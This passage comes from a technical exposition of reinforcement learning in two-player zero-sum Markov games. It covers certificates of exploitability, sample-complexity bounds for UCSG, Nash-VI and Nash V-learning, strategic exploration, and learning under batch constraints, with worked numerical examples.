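The learner plays a2 for six phases because the missing entry, (a2, b1), could still be high, and the opponent answers with b1 every time. After 32 rounds the upper end for (a2, b1) has fallen to 0.24, which is below the 0.25 that a1 guarantees, so the learner switches to a1 and needs no more observations of (a2, b1). The opponent then plays b1 against a1, which adds data on the entry that determines a1's worst case.

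### A certificate for each policy

The last column of the table is the main part of a certificate, an upper bound on how exploitable a policy is that the learner can compute. Let High be the optimistic value of the policy in phase k, which is its worst-case value in the learner's favourable game. Let Low be the average reward predicted by the opponent's search for the opponent's reply. Let γ_k be the planning tolerance from the previous section, 1/√t for a phase that starts at step t.

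The true game is in the plausible set with high probability. The learner picked the set's most valuable game to within γ_k, so V* cannot be much higher than High. The opponent picked the worst outcome in the set to within γ_k, so the policy's true worst-case value cannot be much lower than Low:

V* ≤ High + γ_k

worst-case value of the policy ≥ Low − γ_k

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the certificate, which Wei and colleagues call u_k:

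exploitability of the policy ≤ u_k = High − Low + 2γ_k

After the run, the learner keeps the policy with the smallest u_k. It can calculate High and Low without using the diameter D, the game value or the true transition probabilities, because both describe games that it constructed from its own counts. The learner needs to store only the best policy so far and its certificate.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the plausible set contains the true game in all phases at once. In that case every certificate is valid, so choosing the smallest of several thousand does not mean choosing one that happens to be too low, which is the usual risk when choosing the smallest of many estimates.

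A certificate can be much larger than the true exploitability. In phase 7 of the example, a1 is already perfectly robust, but its certificate is 0.136 because the learner is still unsure of a1's payoff. Planning is exact in a one-step game, so γ_k is zero. *Maximin Action Identification* uses a stopping rule that is less affected by this uncertainty because it compares an action only with its rivals. At a tolerance of 0.1, the rule would accept a1 in phase 7, because a1 guarantees at least 0.182 and a2 guarantees at most 0.24, a gap of at most 0.058. But the rule is for games in which the opponent sees the learner's action, so the learner gains nothing by randomising.

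*Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020) gives similar certificates for extensive-form games, which branch like a tree and can include hidden information. Its algorithm maintains an optimistic and a pessimistic version of the game, and at any time it can compute a bound on the duality gap of the two players' average strategies.

*Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2024) gives a stopping rule for one-player problems. The learner computes an upper bound on the best possible long-run average reward and a lower bound on that of its candidate policy, and stops when they differ by at most ε. The guarantee holds no matter how the learner chooses its actions, although a learner that explores badly may never stop. It returns the policy that looks best at the lower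 ends of the intervals, whereas UCSG keeps one of the optimistic policies it played.

### Why the last policy or the highest-scoring one can be bad

An optimistic learner can return to a bad policy late in a run. Playing an action narrows its interval and lowers the upper end, which stays fixed once the learner stops playing that action. Suppose the learner in the small game stopped playing a2 after 27 observations of (a2, b1) instead of 32, as could happen in a larger game where some other count ended the phase. The upper end for that entry would then stay at about 0.261.

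The upper end for a1 falls below 0.261 once the count for (a1, b1) reaches 25,600, and the learner then tries a2 again for 27 rounds. If the run stops there, the last policy is a2, which has the lowest possible worst-case value, even though the learner has played the robust action a1 for more than 25,000 rounds. Keeping the policy with the smallest certificate avoids this mistake, because the certificate for a2 is 0.26 in that phase and the one for a1 was already 0.024 in the phase before.

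Other self-play methods have a different problem with the last policy. In the simplest kind, each side keeps shifting its policy towards whatever does better against the other's current policy. In the matching game, a learner who leans towards the first action drives the opponent to the second, the learner follows, and the opponent moves back. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that when the only equilibrium requires randomising, such play circles the equilibrium without reaching it, while the average of the policies over time does converge. The paper therefore calls reporting the final checkpoint a methodological error. UCSG does not circle in this way because it solves a whole game in every phase, so its last policy is at risk only from late exploration.

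Keeping the policy with the highest observed reward is no safer, because the opponent is also exploring and its choices can make a bad policy look good. If the learner has no data on either reply to a2, both replies have a lower end of 0, and the opponent may happen to try b2 first. The learner then earns 0.75 per round on average, more than any other combination pays, even though a2 has the lowest worst-case value. Short phases also make the observed reward less reliable, because a phase ends after one step if the players reach a combination they have never tried, and its average reward may then be a single lucky reward of 1.

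Keeping a random one of the learner's past policies works when play restarts every H steps, as the first section showed. Tuynman and colleagues explain why turning low regret into a good policy is harder without restarts. Regret adds up rewards over a limited time, but a policy can earn well for a long time and still have a poor long-run average. For any N, they construct a one-player problem in which a policy that is not ε-optimal does better than the best policy for at least N steps, so no run length based only on the numbers of states and actions is long enough for every problem. The certificate avoids this difficulty because High and Low are long-run averages in plausible games, not sums of rewards received.

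### How long a run must be

The certificate is useful only if some phase eventually has a small one. Wei and colleagues prove this by reusing their regret analysis. Let Q be the average reward of the phase's two policies in the learner's favourable game, R their average reward in the true game, and W the true worst-case value of the learner's policy. Then:

V* − W = (V* − High) + (High − Q) + (Q − R) + (R − Low) + (Low − W)

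Each of the outer two terms is at most γ_k. High − Q is never positive, because High is the policy's worst case in the favourable game. That leaves Q − R and R − Low, which compare the same two policies in two games with slightly different transition probabilities. The proof does not need the imaginary opponent of the previous section, because the real opponent keeps a single policy throughout the phase.

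The estimation errors add up slowly. The possible error for a combination with n observations is proportional to √(S/n). If L steps are spread over the SAB combinations of state and actions, the errors sum to about √S·√(SAB·L). Each error costs at most about D in future reward, so the total is about DS√(AB·L). The proof needs this sum only for the phases whose policies are worse than ε, so L can stand for the number of steps in those phases alone. Every one of these steps has an exploitability above ε, so their total exploitability is at least εL. Leaving out logarithms, constants and a smaller term:

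εL ≤ DS√(AB·L)

√L ≤ DS√(AB)/ε

L ≤ D²S²AB/ε²

The same argument bounds the number of steps in phases whose certificate exceeds ε, because u_k is at most (Q − R) + (R − Low) + 2γ_k. The selection rule needs this bound. If the proof bounded only the true exploitability, a long run would contain a good policy, but the learner might not recognise it.

Phases in which the estimates are still too rough for the travel-time argument of the previous section add a fixed number of steps. Wei and colleagues' two sample complexity bounds are:

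stronger assumption: D³S⁵AB + D²S²AB/ε²

weaker assumption, with an extra condition: DS²AB/ε³

The two assumptions are those of the previous section. The extra condition is that the opponent can also get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, whatever the learner does, so the learner's policy cannot keep the opponent from reaching states it needs to test. The small game satisfies this condition. Against any learner policy, the opponent can reach the win state with probability at least 0.5 per round and the lose state with probability at least 0.75, so no trip takes more than four steps on average.

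For the weaker assumption, the proof again divides play into blocks of h steps. This adds an error of about D/h per step, so h must be about D/ε to keep the error near ε. Learning the transition probabilities well enough for blocks of that length takes about hS²AB/ε² steps, and substituting D/ε for h gives DS²AB/ε³.

The extra factor of 1/ε may come from the proof. *A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021) proves a regret bound of order √T against an arbitrary opponent under the weaker assumption, compared with T^(2/3) for UCSG. Its analysis works with the infinite game directly instead of cutting it into blocks. Regret of order √T corresponds to 1/ε² in the calculation above. But the bound applies to a learner facing a live opponent and does not by itself provide a certificate for choosing a policy.

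Some assumption about how easily states can be reached is unavoidable. Tuynman and colleagues prove that learning a one-player problem can take a number of steps at least proportional to A^(S−1)/ε, even when state values differ by at most S. In their example, only one state gives a reward, and a learner who leaves it must perform one exact sequence of actions to return. With 20 states and 4 actions, A^(S−1) is about 270 billion. The diameter D is also very large in such problems, so the result does not rule out bounds that depend on D.

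Wei and colleagues leave open the case where the two players can reach every state only by cooperating. Low regret is impossible in general there, because a live opponent could refuse to cooperate. A learner who controls both players could make them cooperate while exploring, and Wei and colleagues think a polynomial number of samples might then be enough.

### The numbers for a 20-state game

Take a game with D = 10, S = 20 and three actions per player, so AB = 9, and ask for a tolerance of ε = 0.1. Without constants and logarithms, the part of the first bound that depends on ε is:

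D²S²AB/ε² = 100 × 400 × 9 / 0.01 = 3.6 × 10⁷ steps

The fixed part is:

D³S⁵AB = 1,000 × 3,200,000 × 9 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ steps

The fixed part is 800 times larger than the 1/ε² term. They are equal when ε² = 1/(DS³) = 1/80,000, so the 1/ε² term is larger only when ε is below about 0.0035. The second bound has no fixed part, and it also applies to every game that meets the stronger assumption. The table compares the two bounds for this game.

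| ε | 1/ε² term alone | First bound in full | Second bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 × 10⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 3.6 × 10⁷ |
| 0.01 | 3.6 × 10⁹ | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.001 | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 3.9 × 10¹¹ | 3.6 × 10¹³ |

At a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem with the worse rate gives a budget 800 times smaller. The theorem with the better rate gives the smaller budget only once the tolerance falls to about 0.01.

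The fixed part is so large because the travel-time argument requires transition probabilities accurate to 1/(8DS²), which is 1/32,000 here, even if the learner would accept a policy that falls short by 0.1. That accuracy takes about D²S⁴AB visits to each state, or 144 million. Play may visit a given state only once every D steps, and the proof adds up the steps needed for all S states, which gives D³S⁵AB.

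This bound may be much larger than necessary. For one-player problems, Tuynman and colleagues have an online algorithm that needs about SAD²/ε² + S²AD³ steps. The second term, which does not depend on ε, is smaller than the corresponding term of Wei and colleagues by a factor of S³, or 8,000 in this example. The algorithm also requires only that each state can be reached from every other under some policy.

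A learner who knows D could also shrink the fixed term by discarding every plausible game in which the values of two states differ by more than D under some pair of policies. This never discards the true game. But Wei and colleagues know of no practical algorithm for finding the best of the remaining games.

The learner can stop before either budget runs out, as soon as a certificate falls below ε. UCSG still needs a maximum run length T in advance, because the width of its intervals depends on the logarithm of T. How soon the learner can stop depends on the constants and logarithms that the bounds leave out. Suppose that a run of 3.6 × 10⁷ steps visits each of the 180 combinations of state and actions 200,000 times. At δ = 0.05, the plausible transition probabilities for each combination can differ from the estimates by up to 0.055 in total. If the values of two states can differ by 10,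 High and Low can then be 0.55 apart, so the certificate may still be far above 0.1. Guaranteeing a difference of 0.1 under the same conditions would take about 1.1 billion steps, which is 30 times the simplified figure but still far below the fixed term.

All these data requirements grow with the number of states, so they are impractical for games with very large state spaces. *The Power of Exploiter* (2021) applies the same division of roles to episodic games of this size, with a learner that chooses from a given set of candidate value functions instead of filling in a table. A main player follows the most optimistic candidate that fits the data, and an exploiter uses the same data to compute an approximate best response to the main player. The idea of an exploiter comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which trained some agents specifically to find weaknesses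 in others.

Earlier methods chose both players' policies together from upper and lower bounds, which works only under a strong assumption that many large games do not meet. The exploiter makes this assumption unnecessary. When value functions are linear in d known features and the total reward per episode is at most 1, about H²d²/ε² episodes are enough, regardless of the number of states. The algorithm stops once its optimistic and pessimistic values are close enough. However, its two planning steps are computationally impractical in general, a problem that was still unsolved even for a single player when the paper appeared.

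## Exploring by self-play

UCSG works only if the players can reach every state in about D steps on average. Self-play doesn't need this assumption when play restarts from the same state every H steps, because a policy's worst-case value is then an expected reward from that starting state. A state that no pair of policies reaches with probability above p can change that value by at most pH, so the learner can ignore it if p is tiny. The learner can find the states that matter only by playing.

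*Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bai and Jin, 2020) was among the first papers to prove that exploring by self-play works. Its algorithm, VI-ULCB, keeps an upper and a lower estimate of the future reward in every situation. In 2021, Liu and colleagues improved on it with Optimistic Nash Value Iteration (Nash-VI), which needs fewer episodes and runs in polynomial time.

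### One episode of Nash-VI

For each step, state and pair of actions, Nash-VI stores an upper and a lower Q-value, which are estimates of the total reward from that point to the end of the episode. They start at H and 0, the largest and smallest possible totals. Before each episode the algorithm works backwards from the last step, as in Shapley's method, and recalculates both numbers for every combination it has seen:

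upper Q(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + average upper V of the next state + γ + β

lower Q(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + average lower V of the next state − γ − β

The averages are over the next states that followed this combination in past play, and β and γ are margins for uncertainty. Upper Q is at most H and lower Q is at least 0. A combination with no data keeps an upper Q of H and a lower Q of 0.

At each state, the algorithm then chooses a joint distribution π over pairs of actions. The state's upper and lower V are the averages of its upper and lower Q under π. The backward calculation ends at the first step with an upper and a lower value for the starting state. If the difference between them is the smallest so far, the algorithm saves π. Both players then play one episode according to π, and the algorithm updates its counts and transition estimates.

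After the last episode, the algorithm splits the saved π into its marginal policies, one per player. The learner's probability of playing a is the sum of π(a, b) over all b, and the opponent's probability of playing b is the sum of π(a, b) over all a. The selection rule works like the certificate u_k in the previous section, because the algorithm can compute the difference between the two values without knowing the true game.

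### Why there are two margins

The margin β covers the error from having seen a combination only t times. Leaving out logarithms, its simpler version is about H/√t + H²S/t. VI-ULCB has only this kind of margin, and it must be about √S times larger there because the upper estimate must cover the reward of a best response to the current policy, and that policy depends on the same data as the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a quantity fixed in advance, so the margin must hold for every possible set of next-state values at once.

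Nash-VI avoids this by splitting the next-state value into two parts. The first is the value under equilibrium play, which does not depend on the data, so the ordinary margin is enough. The second is the amount by which a best response could exceed the equilibrium value, which is at most upper V minus lower V at the next state. The algorithm therefore sets γ to c/H times the average of this difference, for a constant c, so γ shrinks as the two estimates approach each other. Because the algorithm adds γ to upper Q and subtracts it from lower Q, γ widens the difference by a factor of at most about 1 + 2c/H per step. Over H steps, these factors multiply to less than the constant e^(2c).

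The smaller β reduces the number of episodes by a factor of S, and Liu and colleagues remove a further factor of H by basing β on the observed variance of the next state's value instead of its largest possible range. The future reward can vary by up to H at every step, which would allow the variances along one episode to add up to about H³, but they add up to only about H².

### The equilibrium at each state

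When the algorithm chooses π at a state, the learner wants a high upper Q and the opponent wants a low lower Q. These are different tables, so one player's gain is no longer the other's loss. VI-ULCB computes a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game, a problem in the class PPAD-complete, for which computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm. Nash-VI instead uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, which Xie and colleagues introduced to this field. This is a joint distribution π over pairs of actions such that neither player would do better on average by committing to one action in advance while the other keeps following π:

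average of upper Q(a, b) ≥ average of upper Q(a*, b), for every learner action a*

average of lower Q(a, b) ≤ average of lower Q(a, b*), for every opponent action b*

A linear program finds such a distribution quickly. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the two conditions, and so do some distributions in which the players' choices depend on each other. Suppose the players know that (a1, b2) and (a2, b1) each give a reward of 0.5 and have never tried (a1, b1) or (a2, b2). Both players prefer the untried pairs, since the learner optimistically assumes a reward of 1 and the opponent a reward of 0. Tossing one shared coin to choose between (a1, b1) and (a2, b2) is then a coarse correlated equilibrium, and every round gives new data. If the players tossed separate coins, they would choose an untried pair only half the time. They can share a coin in self-play because one algorithm controls both of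 them.

In the small game, with 400 observations of every combination except (a2, b1) and the same 95% intervals as before, optimism leads both players to choose (a2, b1), the only coarse correlated equilibrium. Its upper value starts at 1 and its lower value at 0. After 19 rounds, its upper value has fallen to 0.312, below the 0.318 for (a1, b1), so the players switch to (a1, b1) and the difference between the upper and lower values drops to 0.136. UCSG took 32 rounds to switch because it changes policy only when a count has doubled.

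### Why a small difference means a robust policy

Let μ and ν be the marginal policies of π in some episode. The upper value of the starting state is at least what the best learner policy could earn against ν. The proof works backwards from the last step. Suppose the claim holds at the next step. With high probability the margins then make upper Q(s, a, b) at least as large as the true reward from playing a against b and responding optimally to ν afterwards. For any learner action a*:

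upper V(s) = average of upper Q(a, b) ≥ average of upper Q(a*, b) ≥ true value of playing a* against ν, then responding optimally

The first inequality is the learner's condition in the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium. Once the learner has fixed a*, only b is random, so the average depends on ν alone and the correlation between the players no longer matters. Taking the best a* shows that the claim holds at this step too. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the lower value is at most the worst-case value of μ. Subtracting the two gives:

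duality gap of (μ, ν) ≤ upper value − lower value at the starting state

Bai and Jin stress that estimates that only bracket the game value V* would not be enough, because both estimates could be close to V* while the policies in use were still easy to exploit.

The proof of Nash-VI's sample complexity bounds the sum of these differences over all episodes, and the smallest difference is at most the average. The duality gap is therefore at most ε after about H³SAB/ε² + H³S²AB/ε episodes. The 1/ε term is the burn-in, and it is smaller than the 1/ε² term only when ε is below 1/S. With S = 20 and ε = 0.1, it is twice as large, compared with 800 times as large for UCSG in the previous section's example.

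### Learning without a table of action pairs

Nash-VI must estimate what happens after each of the AB pairs of actions. Bai and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that a learner can avoid this, using two algorithms that never build a model of the game.

Nash Q-learning still keeps an upper and a lower Q-value for every pair of actions and uses a coarse correlated equilibrium to choose actions. But it adjusts each value slightly after every visit instead of recalculating all of them from estimated transition probabilities. Each observation updates an estimate only once, using next-state values computed before that observation. Because those values don't depend on the observation, the number of episodes needed grows only linearly with S, and is about H⁵SAB/ε².

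Nash V-learning drops the pairs. The learner keeps one upper value per state and a running loss for each of its own A actions, and the opponent keeps a lower value and losses for its B actions. After the learner plays an action a in a state, it does three things:

1. It moves the state's upper value towards the reward plus the next state's upper value plus a margin.
2. It calculates the loss from this visit, which is H minus the reward and the next state's upper value, and divides it by roughly the probability with which it played a. Without this division, actions that the learner rarely tries would seem to cost little.
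3. It adds the result to the running loss for a and shifts probability away from actions with high running losses.

Neither player uses the other's action in these updates. Methods that shift probability in this way guarantee that after t visits the learner has done nearly as well as its best single action, with an error of about √(A/t), whatever the opponent did. So the number of visits a state needs grows with A for the learner and with B for the opponent, and both players learn from each visit. With 100 actions each, the number of visits needed is proportional to A + B = 200 instead of AB = 10,000. V-ol, the algorithm for hidden opponents in the section on live opponents, adapts this method.

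Nash V-learning needs about H⁶S(A+B)/ε² episodes, so the saving comes with a worse dependence on H. Part of the reason is that both players keep changing their policies, so the algorithm gives more weight to recent visits. With H = 10, half the total weight falls on the latest 6% of visits. Each estimate therefore relies on roughly 1/H of the data.

### Certified policies

Neither algorithm can just return the policy that looked best during training. The upper value of a state mixes updates from many past episodes, in which the players used different policies, so it does not bound what a best response could earn against any one of those policies. Bai and colleagues prove that V* lies between Nash Q-learning's upper and lower values, and that the average difference between them shrinks as 1/√K. This gives the game value but not a policy that achieves it.

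The certified policy from Nash V-learning mixes past policies with the same weights as the value estimates. To play an episode with it, the learner draws a past episode k at random. At every step, it counts the visits to the current state before episode k, draws one of them with the weights that the updates used, and replaces k with the episode of that visit. It then plays the action distribution that it used at that state in that episode.

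Suppose the learner draws episode 800. The starting state has 799 earlier visits, and the learner draws the one from episode 750 and plays the first step as it did then. If the next state had 200 visits before episode 750, the learner draws one of those, perhaps from episode 690, and plays the second step as it did in that episode. Each estimate is a weighted average of rewards and later estimates from these same visits, so a policy that draws visits with the same weights has the estimated value. Applying this reasoning at every step shows that no opponent can push the learner's value far below the estimates.

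The result is a nested mixture of policies that depends on the history of the episode. To play it, the learner must store all K policies, which could mean billions of tables. In Nash Q-learning the draw also depends on both players' last actions, so the learner needs to see what its opponent did. Liu and colleagues also point out that these algorithms have no bound on regret against best responses, so the policies they play during training can be arbitrarily poor. Nash-VI has such a bound and returns an ordinary pair of policies, but it has to solve a linear program at each step and state before every episode.

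### How much room is left

As with regret, a lower bound comes from one-player problems. Games in which only the learner acts need about H³SA/ε² episodes, and games in which only the opponent acts need about H³SB/ε². No algorithm can therefore guarantee success in every game with fewer than about H³S(A+B)/ε² episodes. Bai and Jin's table has H² in this bound, but their lower bound on regret, √(H²S(A+B)T) over T = KH steps, converts to H³, which later papers also give.

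The last column below shows the leading term for H = S = 10, A = B = 5 and ε = 0.1, without constants and logarithms. The total reward per episode can reach 10, so ε is 1% of the range.

| Algorithm | Episodes | Ratio to the lower bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB | H⁴S²AB/ε² | HS·AB/(A+B) | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| Nash Q-learning | H⁵SAB/ε² | H²·AB/(A+B) | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| Nash V-learning | H⁶S(A+B)/ε² | H³ | 10¹⁰ |
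| Later V-learning | H⁵S(A+B)/ε² | H² | 10⁹ |
| Nash-VI | H³SAB/ε² | AB/(A+B) | 2.5 × 10⁷ |
| Lower bound | H³S(A+B)/ε² | 1 | 10⁷ |

Nash-VI's burn-in is as large as its leading term at these values, so its total is 5 × 10⁷. The leading term has the optimal powers of H, S and ε and is suboptimal only in its dependence on the action counts. Nash V-learning needs less data than Nash-VI only when AB/(A+B) exceeds H³. For H = 10 and action sets of equal size, that means more than 2,000 actions per player, or more than 200 with the later version. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) reaches Nash-VI's rate without building a model, but it keeps the factor AB and returns a nested mixture of policies.

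The factor AB applies only when both players move at once. In turn-based games, only one player chooses an action in each state, and Bai and Jin prove that VI-ULCB needs about H⁴S²(A+B)/ε² episodes.

An algorithm with access to a simulator can match the lower bound. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) gives one that needs about H⁴S(A+B)/ε² samples, the same amount of data as H³S(A+B)/ε² episodes of H samples each.

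The gap for online play was still open in November 2026, when a monograph by Chen and colleagues described the limits of online learning in Markov games as unsettled. They do not know whether the best possible bound grows with H³, as it does for one player, or with a higher power of H. Progress requires either a sharper analysis of algorithms like V-learning or a harder example for the lower bound, and researchers have found both difficult.

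### Exploring only what an opponent would allow

All these bounds are for the worst case, in which the learner may have to explore the whole game. In *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Loftin, Saha and colleagues (2021) argue that optimistic self-play explores too much in ordinary games, because two optimistic players cooperate where real opponents would not.

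They illustrate this with a zero-sum version of the prisoner's dilemma. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 0.5, and the players have tried everything except cooperating together. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so each optimistic player assumes it would get 1 from joint cooperation. They can't both be right because the game is zero-sum, so at least one player would get less than 0.5 and would rather defect. The actual reward for joint cooperation therefore cannot change the equilibrium, but VI-ULCB may still use an episode to learn it.

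Strategic ULCB, their alternative, keeps separate policies for exploring and for evaluation. To explore, the learner plays its side of the equilibrium of the zero-sum game whose payoff table is upper Q, and the opponent does the same with lower Q. For evaluation, the players swap tables. In the small game with no data on (a2, b1), the learner explores a2, but its evaluation policy is already a1. The difference between the upper and lower values is 0.818 − 0.182 = 0.636, compared with 1 under Nash-VI, because the upper value is now computed against an opponent who tries to lower it.

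The main experiment is a game with many subtasks, each a 20 × 20 grid in which the learner must move right 19 times in a row to win. Random moves would succeed about once in 500,000 attempts. The learner picks a subtask, and in all but one the opponent can immediately end the game in a tie. Learning to win those subtasks is pointless, since a sensible opponent would never let the learner attempt them.

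Loftin and colleagues ran the game with 10, 30 and 50 decoys. The training that the optimistic algorithms, VI-ULCB and Nash Q-learning, needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of decoys. Strategic ULCB and a strategic version of Nash Q-learning were almost unaffected, and with 50 decoys they still learned faster than the optimistic algorithms did with 10. The researchers gave the optimistic algorithms separate, pessimistic evaluation policies too, so the comparison was fair in that respect. The strategic versions also did better in randomly generated game trees five or six moves deep, which have no deliberate decoys.

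The experiments used small turn-based games with deterministic transitions, and the proof that Strategic ULCB never explores an implausible equilibrium policy also requires deterministic transitions. In general games, Strategic ULCB's guarantee is about 72H⁴S²AB/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the rate of VI-ULCB and is worse than that of Nash-VI by a factor of HS, so the theory does not yet reflect the savings in the experiments.

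### Recent regret bounds and what they measure

Posterior sampling replaces confidence margins with random draws. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (Yueh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which each player starts with a prior over possible games and updates it with the data. Before every episode, each player draws one game at random from its posterior and plays an equilibrium policy for that game. Each player therefore solves only one zero-sum game per episode and does not search through a set of plausible games. The regret after K episodes, averaged over both the prior and play, is at most 37HS√(ABHK log(SABHK)).

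The bound holds against any opponent, but it limits only regret against the opponent actually played. Low regret in self-play therefore does not make either policy robust. Suppose that in the small game the learner always plays a2, while the opponent plays b1 two thirds of the time and b2 one third. The average reward equals the game value, so the regret is zero even though always playing a2 is the most exploitable policy.

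The experiment in the paper has the same limitation. Two players chased each other on a 3 × 3 grid for 10 steps per episode, over 50 runs. When both used posterior sampling, the regret stayed near zero, which shows that they were evenly matched but not that either was hard to exploit. The learner's regret against an opponent who already knew the true equilibrium is more informative. This regret was higher than against the other two opponents tested, but it still grew more slowly than the number of episodes.

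Nayak, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games*, do use the duality gap, but of a modified game. Their players pay a penalty for moving away from fixed reference policies. The size of the move is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a policy μ and a reference μ_ref is the sum over actions of μ(a) ln(μ(a)/μ_ref(a)). It is zero when the two policies agree. For a one-step game the regularised payoff is:

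V(μ, ν) − τ·KL(μ, μ_ref) + τ·KL(ν, ν_ref)

Here τ sets the strength of the penalty. In some self-play methods for training language models, the reference is the pretrained model, so the penalty keeps the trained model close to it.

The penalty makes learning faster because it smooths the best response, which gives each action a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's expected future reward. A small error in the estimated rewards then shifts the policy only slightly, and the resulting loss is proportional to the square of the error. Without the penalty, the same error can move the whole policy from one action to another, and the loss is proportional to the error itself. Errors shrink as 1/√t, so over K episodes they add up to about √K, while their squares add up to about ln K. For games with d known features, Nayak and colleagues prove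 a regret of about d³H⁷(ln K)²/τ, or d^(3/2)H³√K if that is smaller. The number of episodes needed for a gap of ε is then about d³H⁷/(τε), which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

But a policy with zero gap in the regularised game can still be exploitable in the original game. In the small game with τ = 0.1 and reference policies that play each action half the time, the regularised equilibrium plays a1 with probability 0.905. Its exploitability in the original game is 0.024, and no amount of data reduces it. At τ = 0.5, the exploitability is 0.11.

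With uniform references, the duality gap in the original game is at most the regularised gap plus τH(ln A + ln B), because the KL divergence from a uniform policy over A actions cannot exceed ln A at any step. Guaranteeing an original gap of ε through this bound requires τ to be no larger than about ε/H. Substituting that into d³H⁷/(τε) gives d³H⁸/ε², which again scales as 1/ε². The same algorithm also guarantees a regularised gap of ε in about d³H⁶/ε² episodes, without relying on τ. The faster rate therefore helps someone who wants to stay near the reference policy, but not someone whose only goal is robustness in the original game.

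## Collecting the data in a few batches

Nash-VI computes a new policy before every episode, which is practical only if the policy is easy to change. Qiao and Wang (2024), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints*, give the example of self-driving cars, where putting a new policy into the vehicles' firmware takes weeks while millions of cars collect data every second. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where many experts must discuss each change to a treatment plan. Even in simulation, when games are spread over a thousand machines, it is preferable not to synchronise the machines after every game.

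Both papers measure batch complexity, the number of batches M that the learner uses. Before play starts, the learner divides its K episodes into M batches and fixes the length of each. At the start of a batch it chooses a policy for each player, possibly a random mixture of policies, and both players follow these policies until the batch ends. UCSG changes policy rarely but does not fit this definition, because it ends a phase when a count has doubled, which the learner can detect only by watching the counts during play.

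### Eliminating policies in stages

Qiao and Wang's algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies for the learner, initially every policy that depends only on the step and the state. In each stage it estimates how well each candidate would do against every opponent policy, then drops the candidates that cannot be Nash policies. It never removes opponent policies, because any of them might be needed to rule out a candidate.

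If every estimate is accurate to within e, the Nash policy's estimated worst-case value is at least V* − e, and no candidate's estimate is above V* + e. The algorithm drops every candidate whose estimate is more than 2e below the highest, so it keeps the Nash policy. Any other candidate it keeps has an estimate of at least V* − 3e, and therefore a true worst-case value of at least V* − 4e. In the small game, a learner who plays a1 with probability p has a worst-case value of 0.25p. If the estimates happen to be exact, the algorithm keeps the candidates with p of at least 0.6 when e = 0.05, and only those with p of at least 0.9 when e = 0.0125.

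Stage k lasts about K^(1−1/2^k) episodes. For a million episodes, the first four stages have roughly 1,000, 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000 episodes, and a fifth uses up the rest. These lengths give every stage about the same regret, meaning exploitability summed over its episodes. During stage k the learner plays policies that survived the previous stage, and their exploitability is proportional to one over the square root of that stage's length. The regret of stage k is therefore about its length divided by that square root, which is about √K for every stage. For example, 32,000/√1,000 and 178,000/√32,000 are both about 1,000. The number of stages grows only as log log K, so a trillion episodes need six.

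Sometimes a review board or a deployment calendar sets the batch lengths instead of the learner. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (Qiao and Wu, 2026) studies this case for a learner choosing among N actions with random rewards, with no states and no opponent. Its regret bound over T rounds is about √(αNT), where α is the largest ratio between a batch's length and the number of rounds before it. One batch 100 times as long as everything before it can therefore multiply the bound by ten. If no batch is much longer than the play before it, the schedule barely increases the bound.

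### One dataset for every candidate

Estimating all the candidates from a single policy's play is the difficult part, and the algorithm does it in two steps.

The first is crude exploration, which works forward through the episode. For each combination of state and actions at the current step, the algorithm finds the pair of candidate policies most likely to reach it, according to its transition estimates for earlier steps. It plays an equal mixture of these pairs for one batch and uses the data to estimate the transitions at this step. Exploring the next step requires these estimates, so crude exploration takes H batches. About H² observations of a transition are enough to estimate its probability to within a factor of 1 ± 1/H, and these errors compound to at most a constant factor over H steps.

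Some transitions never reach that count. In the algorithm's model of the game, they lead instead to an absorbing state, an extra state that play never leaves. A rough calculation gives the size of the resulting error when crude exploration lasts T episodes:

1. Each step gets T/H episodes, so a transition seen fewer than H² times has a probability of at most about H³/T under the mixture.
2. The mixture spends a share 1/(SAB) of its time on the policies that best reach the combination in question. No candidate can therefore make the transition with probability above about H³SAB/T.
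3. There are at most HS²AB transitions, and misjudging one costs at most H in reward. The total error is about H⁵S³A²B²/T.

The second step, fine exploration, finds one mixture of the remaining policies that covers them all. Coverage of a candidate pair of policies is measured by dividing the probability that the pair reaches a given combination of step, state and actions by the probability that the mixture does, then adding up these ratios over all combinations. Zhang and colleagues proved that some mixture keeps the corresponding sum at or below HSA for every candidate in a one-player problem, and in a game the limit becomes HSAB. In the small game, playing all four action pairs equally often gives a sum of exactly 4 for every candidate. Once only candidates with p of at least 0.6 remain, the mixture plays a2 at most 40% of the time, but no candidate plays a2 more often than that either,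 so having less data on a2 does less harm.

Because of this limit, the algorithm can use a batch of T episodes to estimate every candidate's value to within about √(H³S²AB/T), apart from the error due to the absorbing state. Crude exploration takes so many batches that the algorithm runs it only in the first two stages. Each fine exploration takes two batches, one for the new mixture and one that replays the mixture from crude exploration. With H = 10 and a million episodes, the algorithm uses 30 batches in total, compared with a million policies for Nash-VI.

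### What the saving costs

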